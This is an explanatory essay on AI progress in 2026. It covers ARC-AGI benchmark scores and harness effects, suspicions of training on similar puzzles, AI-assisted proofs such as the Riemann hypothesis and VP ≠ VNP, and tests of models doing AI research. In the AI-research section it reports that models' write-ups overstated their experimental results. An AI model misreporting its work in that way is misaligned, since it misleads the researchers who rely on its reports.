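The original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, went largely unsolved for about five years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models larger didn't help much. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in its technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that base models still did poorly on these puzzles in March 2026.

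Scores rose sharply in 2024. A competition entry that retrained its network on each new puzzle reached 53.5%, and in December OpenAI's reasoning model o3 set a new high score. ARC Prize wrote in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3." By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

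Pretraining alone therefore didn't give models a usable ability to work out a new rule from three examples. A chain of thought probably helps because a model can propose a rule, check it against the examples and try another if the rule doesn't fit.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same format but puzzles that may require several steps, or rules that apply one after another. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle, up from about 30 in the first version. Two to ten people tried each puzzle, and at least two solved it. The foundation therefore says that people can solve 100% of the puzzles, but this doesn't mean that a typical person solves them all.

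The best models solved only a few per cent at first. By the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% at $0.81 per puzzle. The company Poetiq raised this to 54%, at $31 per puzzle, with software that repeatedly improves the model's answers. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes a later version, in which the model writes a program for each puzzle and the system runs it, checks it and fixes errors. This works because the demonstrations include the correct outputs, so the system can reject many wrong rules before it submits an answer.

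Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026. In the foundation's own competition, where entries run offline, the best score on the private puzzles rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. The winner was Yi-Chia Chen of Fields Model, an Austrian non-profit initiative. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the 85% target that had stood since the competition began. The winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), gives the same figures.

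### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with 135 small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the goal and the rules. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player should have learned so far.

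*Schema* (2026) reports that the foundation published 25 games, kept 55 "semi-private" games for its own tests of models, and kept 55 private ones for the competition. The designers considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined.

The score for a completed level compares the number of moves a model makes with a human baseline:

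(human actions / model actions)².

If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Only moves in the game count, so thinking doesn't lower the score. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, a model got no bonus at launch for beating the baseline, and later levels carry more weight. If each level were weighted by its number, from 1 for the first to 6 for the sixth, a model that matched the baseline on the first level of a six-level game and then got stuck would score 1/21, or about 5%.

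The squared penalty is meant to stop brute force. Dries Smit won an earlier preview contest with a program that searched only among actions that changed the picture. In an interview with the podcaster Tim Scarfe, Smit discusses why this approach failed once the organisers began scoring efficiency.

Descriptions of the human baseline differ. At launch, it was the second-best of ten first-time players. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* described it as the median among players who completed the level, which is easier to match. If the second-best player took 10 actions and the median player 15, a model that took 30 would score 11% by the first baseline and 25% by the second. The earliest and latest scores may not be strictly comparable, but a change of baseline can't explain most of the rise, since a model scores zero on any level it doesn't finish.

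A score of 100% is also well above what most people achieve. OpenAI estimates from the official game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Someone who finished every level with 44% more actions than the baseline would also score about 48%.

### From under 1% to 100%

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the harness, the software that controls what a model sees and can remember between moves. The foundation's standard harness is meant to treat all models alike. Provider adapters use the memory features that each developer built for its own model. The figures are percentage scores on the foundation's unpublished games.

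| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37 | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43 | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and the reasoning that went with them. The models often noticed what an action did but didn't turn this into a rule for the whole game, so the early failures were not mainly failures to see what was happening. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth move that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never worked out that it should rotate the container and then pour to reproduce a target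 pattern.

The models also misidentified unfamiliar games as Tetris, Frogger, Pong or Breakout, then wasted moves on actions that would have made sense in those games. GPT-5.5 once correctly described a mirror effect but kept comparing the game to others instead of acting on what it had found.

Sometimes a model won a level with the wrong rule. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 moves using the mistaken rule that a click teleported its character. The mistake didn't matter on that level, but the second level required the real rule, which involved matching shapes and pushing them, and the model never recovered. Like the network that swaps a word's end letters, it had a rule that worked on everything it had seen so far.

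Four months later, GPT-6 Astra, run with the provider adapter and its maximum reasoning setting, used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It kept notes in its own shorthand, recording object positions, what each control did and the order of its planned moves. Once a strong model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models to need many more moves than people even after they could solve the games.

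That efficiency is measured only in moves. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while human testers cost about $13 per game before bonuses. By Chollet's definition, Astra learned these games from very little experience of them, but the computation was expensive. The definition also does not settle how much earlier training on other games contributed.

### What the harness measures

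OpenAI raised the harness problem before it released Astra. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move, though the model could still see its earlier moves and short notes on them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

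OpenAI changed two settings so that GPT-5.6 Sol kept its private reasoning and summarised old material, which OpenAI calls compaction, instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. The 38.3% is not comparable with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, although some coverage compared them, because Opus 5's score came from the semi-private games. Those games were harder for GPT-5.6 Sol than the public ones, and it had scored only 7.8% on them with the official harness.

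The foundation argues for a common harness because it allows fair comparisons and because a truly general system shouldn't need outside help. Hand-made harnesses warrant caution. With one built for a known game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The people who wrote the harness supplied most of the intelligence behind the first score.

Chollet accepted that OpenAI's settings were different. In comments quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings available to every customer if testers report the settings and the cost. The foundation now publishes scores for both kinds of harness.

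Astra's results with different reasoning settings help to show what each harness measures. The figures are percentages on the semi-private games.

| Harness | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra high | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 35.2 | 17.5 | 38.6 | 54.8 | 59.3 | 62.7 |
| Provider adapter | 96.7 | 98.0 | 98.4 | 99.9 | 98.4 | 98.6 |

The amount of reasoning made almost no difference with the adapter but mattered a great deal with the standard harness, probably because the standard harness made the model reconstruct much of its understanding of the game from its notes on every turn. The low setting did worse than no reasoning at all, possibly because a model with its private reasoning switched off does more of its thinking in visible text, which it can keep.

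The 99.9% is better evidence than the standard score of whether Astra can work out unfamiliar rules, because the model's parameters are the same in both conditions, the adapter contains no knowledge of the games, and human testers could remember their own reasoning from one move to the next. The standard score also depends on how well Astra chooses what to write down when everything else will be lost. That skill is useful, but a model that lacks it may still understand the game.

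Results from harnesses that let a model run code are harder to interpret. In one harness, PRO-LONG, Astra wrote a maze solver, combat rules and a model of moving patrols for a single game. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its software.

Still, the performance of good harnesses seems to come mostly from the model. ARC Prize (2026) awarded a mid-year prize to Tufa Labs for a system in which an open model with 27 billion parameters plays by writing and running Python. The team found that hand-crafted tools made the system worse, and attributed its progress to better base models and the use of images. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition in December with a score of 72.56%.

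### Training on similar puzzles

Keeping the test puzzles private prevents a model from memorising their answers, but it can't stop developers from training on similar ones. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles. If they cover enough of the possible rules, the model can more often recognise a rule it has practised instead of having to discover one. In the made-up example, it might already have practised "keep the largest shape" thousands of times.

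Chollet and colleagues believe that something like this happened with the first two versions, though they can't tell whether it was deliberate. Their evidence is a passage of reasoning in which Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. Those are the standard ARC colour codes, but the prompt contained only grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours. This is strong evidence that the model's training data contained ARC material, but Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure how much that material improved the score.

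They conclude more broadly that reasoning models work well only in domains where the base model has enough knowledge and answers can be checked automatically. They say human reasoning isn't bound to knowledge in this way. The claim about models fits the finding that training on mathematics helped little with law and medicine. The claim about people seems overstated, since a person who knows no law will also reason badly about a legal case. The ARC puzzles avoid that problem for people by requiring only core knowledge, so they are a fair way to compare people with models. By late 2026 the difference in scores had largely disappeared.

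The same suspicion arose over ARC-AGI-3 when Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, because Anthropic had developed the model after the benchmark's format became public. Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games. It scored 43.4, statistically level with Claude Fable 5, although it was well ahead of Anthropic's Fable-class models on ARC-AGI-3. Its improvement over Claude Opus 4.8 was also much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning said this fits training on data from the same genre, though the Witness results can't show what data Anthropic used.

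Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad result on an unusual game may be an isolated regression, The Decoder reported. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite being far behind overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 improved across Witness as a whole, but by less.

The smaller overall gain is better evidence than the single game, but the ARC-AGI-3 scoring rule may exaggerate the contrast. A model that halves its moves on a level, from four times the human number to twice the human number, raises its score on that level from about 6% to 25%. The same improvement could look modest under a different scoring rule.

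Targeted training therefore remains plausible but unproven for Opus 5, and the same is true of Astra, which was released about six months after the benchmark. Even if both companies trained on many games, their models still had to work out the rules of unpublished games that the designers had tried to make unlike one another. That would be generalisation to new rules within a familiar format. Sutskever's view predicts this kind of success once developers have trained on something similar, so the scores don't refute it. But they count against the stronger claim that trained models can only repeat solutions they have seen. A private test in an unfamiliar format would help to distinguish general skill at learning from skill at this kind of game.

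### Gradient descent on one puzzle at a time

The model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so everything it learns about a new puzzle is in the text it reads and writes. Test-time training changes the parameters as well. The method behind the winning competition entries of 2024 and 2025 typically works like this:

1. Make many variants of the puzzle by turning, flipping or recolouring all its grids in the same way. A grid has eight orientations, and nine colours can swap places in 362,880 ways, so one puzzle gives up to 2.9 million variants.
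2. Hide the output of one demonstration in each variant, and train the network for a short time to predict it.
3. Use the adjusted network on the real test input.

The winning network of 2025 had about 4 billion parameters and had trained beforehand on many artificial puzzles. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, uses no pretraining. It starts with random parameters for every puzzle and trains only on that puzzle. It searches for the network that describes the puzzle's grids in the fewest bits, using gradient descent to approximate the minimum-description-length learner from the section on logic problems. It takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card.

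The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, keeps a current answer and a separate working state. It uses the question and the current answer to update the working state several times, then revises the answer. It repeats this cycle up to 16 times. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a somewhat larger network, trained from scratch on ARC puzzles in about four hours on one processor. The table compares these networks' percentage scores with those of Claude Opus 5. The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences mean little.

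| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20 | 4 |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 45 | 8 |
| Cognizant's model | 75 million | 76 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Not public | 97.5 | 90.4 |

CompressARC is the most informative case, because it could not have learned anything from other puzzles. Gradient descent found the right rule from a few demonstrations in a fifth of the puzzles, without the thousands of examples that the networks in earlier sections needed. This worked because the designers had built suitable assumptions into the network and its loss. A preference for short descriptions also helps more here than in SimpleLogic, since people who write puzzles usually have a simple rule in mind.

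The trained network can solve only one puzzle, but the training procedure generalises to many puzzles with different rules. A large reasoning model instead uses one set of parameters for every puzzle and for many other tasks.

All three small systems scored about a sixth to a quarter as high on ARC-AGI-2 as on ARC-AGI-1, while Opus 5 lost only seven points. The small systems may have learned mostly single-step rules, which would be enough for much of ARC-AGI-1. Small networks can do better on ARC-AGI-2, though. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch reached 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard in 2026.

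Moderate ARC scores don't require gradient descent. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that searches for short programs matching the demonstrations. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, using about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time for each. Combined with the winning neural system of 2025, which had scored 24% alone, it reached 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, so the two methods probably solve partly different puzzles. An ARC score measures whether a system found the right rules, but gives little evidence of whether it did so by search, by recognising familiar patterns or by something closer to human reasoning.

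### What a perfect score proves

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that a perfect score would not prove artificial general intelligence, and it repeated the warning after Astra's result. It says that Astra can efficiently build a working model of an unfamiliar game and reach goals without instructions, and calls this meaningful progress towards generalisation. But the games have a narrow format, fixed rules with no element of chance, and goals that a player either reaches or doesn't, all of which real work often lacks.

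That caution is reasonable, but much has changed. In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues wrote that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation leading to paradigm-shifting innovation were still science fiction. Eight months later, a model was adapting to new games in fewer moves than the human baseline. Only the part of their claim about innovation remains, and none of the three ARC versions tests that.

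The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will test what the organisers call the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones. This may be hard to reconcile with Chollet's criterion, from December 2024, that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Ordinary people can work out the rules of a small game in a few minutes, but few would find it easy to invent something new.

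## Open problems in mathematics and AI research in 2026

In 2026, language models proved theorems that people had tried and failed to prove for decades. Nobody had published proofs of these theorems, so a model that could only repeat its training data would have proved none of them.

The claim that models only recombine what they have seen is harder to test, because every proof, whether by a person or a model, combines accepted facts by accepted rules. Testing the claim requires judging how far the combination is from anything already published and how much of it a person supplied. Three proofs from November and December differ in both respects. Models have done much worse on some open-ended research into AI itself, which suggests that their success in mathematics has causes particular to that field.

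### The Riemann hypothesis

The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

where s is a complex number. (The sum works only if the real part of s is above 1, but mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function.) The same function is also a product with one factor, 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ), for each prime p, so facts about ζ become facts about primes. Apart from some well-understood zeros at the negative even numbers, Riemann proposed that ζ(s) is zero only where the real part of s is 1/2.

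If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error in Carl Friedrich Gauss's estimate of how many primes there are up to a given number can't grow much faster than that number's square root. For one million, the square root is 1,000. There are 78,498 primes up to one million, and *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) gives Gauss's estimate as about 78,627.

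Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, after about six weeks of work with Claude. It also covers the generalised hypothesis, which makes the same statement about a family of related functions. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, where polynomials play the role of whole numbers.

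Stepanov's method counts the solutions of an equation by constructing a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats. If it has a zero repeated m times at each of N solutions, then Nm ≤ d, so N is at most d/m. Differentiation shows how often a zero repeats. For example, (t − 2)³ and its first two derivatives are all zero at t = 2, so that zero counts three times. Whole numbers can't be differentiated this way, so the method doesn't carry over to them directly.

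Alpöge replaced differentiation with a chain of theta lifts, an established tool for turning one highly symmetric function into another. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Claude suggested the square root of X, a quantity in the argument. The breakthrough came on 15 November, when they combined several existing methods. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that Claude contributed important ideas to the combination.

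The main ingredients were therefore known, but the connection between them was new. The mathematician Terence Tao had said in a March interview, quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge's account fits the second, but mathematicians are still studying the proof and may find that it also contains new mathematics. Alpöge has not yet mastered the parts that Claude worked out, and warned that a summary of them "might make zero sense".

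Alpöge contributed to the proof by choosing the starting point and finding the substitute for differentiation, but wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". An earlier attempt suggests that the starting point mattered. In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had drawn on decades of earlier research to raise the proven minimum share of zeros that satisfy it from 41.6% to 67.2%. The number theorist James Maynard told reporters that there was "no pathway for any of these approaches" to the full hypothesis, according to TechSpot. That may still be right, since the proof three months later took a different approach.

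### Checking 17 million lines

The proof is too long for anyone to read in full. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments, and said that a written draft came to more than 250,000 pages. Lean's small core program, the kernel, checks whether each step follows from earlier ones. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

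Lean's kernel can't check whether a theorem states what its author intended, so Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, confirmed that the theorem matches the Riemann hypothesis as defined in Lean's standard library. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms, compiled all 175,187 files, and ran several independent checkers, one of which took about 28 minutes. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. Another team has since compressed the proof to about 76,000 lines.

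This kind of checking also keeps small errors from adding up and ruining the result, as they do in long puzzle solutions, because the checker reports each invalid step and the model can try again.

### The permanent and the determinant

Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. The conjecture compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. If the rows are (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with n rows, the permanent adds n! products, each of which takes one number from every row and every column. The determinant uses the same products but subtracts half of them.

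With 13 rows there are over six billion products, as NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* points out. A method taught in most linear algebra courses finds the determinant in roughly n³ steps, or about 2,200 for 13 rows. Nobody had found a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and the new proofs show that none exists if the calculation uses only additions and multiplications. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations must be at least

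2^(c · (log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c > 0 and all large n.

With logarithms to base 2, this is the same as n^(c · (log n)^(1/3)). The exponent has no upper limit, so the expression eventually exceeds n², n¹⁰ and every other fixed power of n. But the exponent grows very slowly, and (log n)^(1/3) reaches 3 only when n is about 134 million.

Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, describes the method of Anthropic's proof in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). A variant of Strassen's asymptotic spectrum, a tool from the study of matrix multiplication, splits the problem into two cases. An argument about the rank of a matrix settles one case, and diagonalisation, which constructs something that differs from every candidate on a list, settles the other. These are all established techniques. But the proof uses almost no algebraic geometry, which is surprising because a well-known research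 programme had spent years trying to separate the permanent from the determinant that way. If the model had only followed the literature on this problem, it would probably have used that programme's methods.

Anthropic credits the discovery to an internal research version of Claude, which also wrote the 70-page paper and the Lean code. That makes the proof better evidence than the Riemann proof of what a model can do by itself, though people still chose the problem. At release, Anthropic said no human mathematician had checked the proof. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that three independent checkers had accepted it. OpenAI's proof appeared about six hours later and took a partly different approach, according to РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*, so the success doesn't depend on one lucky run.

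### An operator with no invariant subspace

On 2 December, Anthropic published a five-page paper signed by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. An invariant subspace is a line, plane or larger flat space through the origin that a linear transformation maps into itself. For example, the transformation that takes (x, y) to (2x + y, 3y) maps the horizontal axis into itself. With complex numbers, every linear transformation in finitely many dimensions maps at least one line into itself.

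The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the setting of much of quantum mechanics, has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. Claude constructed an operator that has no such subspace.

Claude couldn't have copied this answer from the literature, some of which supported the opposite answer. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recounts that Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof in 2013 that every such operator does have an invariant subspace, but withdrew it after a gap was found. Per Enflo, who had helped settle the problem for the more general Banach spaces in the 1980s, posted another argument for the same conclusion in 2023.

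The method owes a lot to recent work. Claude's operator is a limit of simpler operators that extend larger and larger finite blocks. Applying any one of these blocks enough times turns every vector into zero. On 5 November, while working on the problem, Claude read a construction from a result OpenAI had published in October. OpenAI had worked on an easier problem, finding an operator T with no hyperinvariant subspace, meaning a subspace that every operator commuting with T maps into itself. Such an operator can still have ordinary invariant subspaces.

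OpenAI kept the blocks apart with projections that commute with T. A projection P of this kind rules out a solution to the harder problem, because

T(Px) = P(Tx) for every x.

T therefore maps the range of P into itself, which makes that range an invariant subspace. Claude took an idea that was only weeks old and changed the part that couldn't work, instead linking copies of the same block by small perturbations. It had a proof by 14 November.

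Anthropic's researchers read the argument and confirmed it. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an outside check with three proof checkers. The auditors also confirmed that the formal statement is about Hilbert spaces and not just Banach spaces. When they removed "closed" from the statement, which makes it false, the proof failed, as it should. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has published a walkthrough for human readers.

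### Known tools and new ones

All three proofs use known tools, but none is a routine application of them. This is evidence against the claim that models only recombine existing work, if recombining means making small variations on published solutions. If it also includes finding new connections between distant areas, the claim is consistent with the proofs, but then much of human mathematics is recombination too. The critics who replied to Chen and colleagues in *Nature* raise a different objection, about the process that produces the answers, and no proof can settle it.

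It's less clear whether models can develop the tools that harder problems need. The usual example is P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that solving it will take new techniques that AI won't find on its own. A month later, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he compared using language models on it to having many cavemen work together to reach the moon. A commenter replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months, and that people have often solved problems that once looked hopeless.

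Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, is more hopeful. Root.cz reports that Aaronson felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off, and that many of the new results share a framework from the geometry of tensors (tables of numbers that can have more than two dimensions). That would mean models are developing methods as well as solving single problems, though the framework may extend existing mathematics, since Strassen's asymptotic spectrum is also a theory of tensors.

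Fortnow is an expert, so the warning about techniques is worth taking seriously, but such forecasts have a poor record. In 2022 Fortnow wrote that machine learning seemed to fail at simple arithmetic and was a long way from filling in the details of a research paper's proofs. Fortnow now admits to not imagining that AI would find the proofs themselves within five years.

### Models as AI researchers

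Results are more mixed in AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the method.

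In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering themselves, including building and running the experiments, but the original authors rejected both results.

*TasteVal*, by Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026), suggests the opposite. In eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts.

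*TasteVal* tested how well a model uses a limited budget on a given task, while Epoch AI's test also required the model to think of a method that no one had shown it. A model could be very good at choosing the next experiment and still not think of the idea worth testing.

### Why mathematics went better

Part of the difference could be due to the models. Anthropic used unreleased models for VP ≠ VNP and the invariant subspace problem, and models are improving quickly at research. Jaffe and Sherburn found that models' efficiency on their tasks had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, a model from six months before Opus 5.5 would be about 0.6 times as efficient as the best expert attempts.

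But Claude Fable 5, which scored only 2% on Epoch AI's test, had also helped to refute the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939. The conjecture holds that if a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant, the map has a polynomial inverse. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes how Alpöge found a counterexample with Fable 5 in July, only weeks after the model's public release. Alpöge's expertise may have helped a good deal. Still, a weak model can't fully explain the low score if the same model did so well in another field.

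News coverage understates how much these results depend on the choice of problems. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), but its AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given, so OpenAI must have tried more than 3,700. At a success rate of 10%, a model would fail on all of three randomly chosen problems 73% of the time. Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues together set three problems, so the models' failures on them are, alone, weak evidence that models are worse at AI research than at mathematics.

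On the other hand, those three problems were probably much easier than the ones on OpenAI's list. People had already found the training method that Epoch AI used as its target, and researchers had already worked on the questions in the two unpublished studies. Experts had tried and failed to solve most of the mathematical problems. Selection explains why we hear of so many proofs and so few failed attempts, but not why a model that can help with a problem from 1939 achieves 2% of a recent improvement in training.

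Feedback is a better explanation. Suppose a solution requires 20 choices, each with ten options of which only one works. Someone who guesses all 20 before learning whether the whole solution is right needs 10²⁰ attempts on average. With feedback after each choice, about 200 guesses are enough. Mathematics falls between these extremes. Lean immediately rejects an invalid step, but a valid step can still lead nowhere. Some results are very easy to check once someone has found them. To verify a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, one can calculate the determinant and find two inputs that give the same output. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that one such check was finished by the morning after the counterexample was announced.

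Experiments in AI research are slower and noisier than checking proofs in mathematics. If a new training method raises a score by one point, but scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of two points, a researcher needs about 32 runs of each method to reduce the standard error of the difference to half a point. A model can also misread an experiment and write a confident report, as both models did in Epoch AI's test. In Lean, by contrast, if a model overstates a theorem, the proof doesn't compile.

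The length of a task seems to matter less than whether the model can check its work along the way. In September, Anthropic announced that Claude had written a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, working largely on its own for 11 days. Mathematicians had already proved the theorem, so the achievement was carrying out a huge task without losing track. The ARC games also give immediate feedback, and GPT-6 Astra learned their unfamiliar rules quickly.

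But slow feedback also hinders people, so it doesn't by itself explain why models would do worse than people at AI research. *TasteVal* even found the model ahead where experiments used the most resources. Training may explain the remaining difference. Developers can give a model huge numbers of mathematical problems whose answers can be checked automatically, and reinforcement learning on such problems can produce new strategies. A research project takes far longer to run, and its result may depend on an expert's judgement that no program can reproduce. Models therefore get much less practice at deciding which idea is worth pursuing.

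Mathematics and programming offer checks both during training and while a model works on a problem, so nobody has yet separated the effects of the two. Researchers could test this by giving a model a reliable checker in a field where it has had little training. If the model did well, feedback during the work would be the more important cause of models' advantage in mathematics and programming. If it did badly, that advantage would come mainly from training.

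In either case, competence would be uneven but more than recitation. Understanding AI raises the possibility of models that solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Neither the proofs nor the research studies test such everyday work, but it also often lacks a quick, objective check.

### Two readings of the evidence

How much the proofs matter for AI research depends on whether the advantages of mathematics are temporary. Patel changed his mind about this in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, a week before the Riemann proof. Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI advanced so fast in mathematics.

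That speed surprised the experts too. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Understanding AI also reports that experienced forecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. There are seven of these problems, each with a million-dollar prize. If people underestimated progress in mathematics this badly, they may be underestimating it in AI research too. *TasteVal*'s three-month doubling time is the best direct evidence that they are.

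The researcher Ege Erdil remained more cautious in a debate on Patel's podcast a week after the Riemann proof. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would yield AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil and Patel were forecasting somewhat different events, so the gap between their forecasts is hard to measure. A slower forecast makes sense if most work is more like inventing a training method than proving a theorem, and if developers can't easily build automatic checks for that work.

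Epoch AI's test could help decide between the two readings if it used methods invented after the model's training cutoff. If a model matched several of them, that would show that the ability to find new ideas extends beyond problems whose solutions a proof checker can verify. If stronger models still recovered only a small part of the gain, success in mathematics would be a poor guide to progress in AI research.
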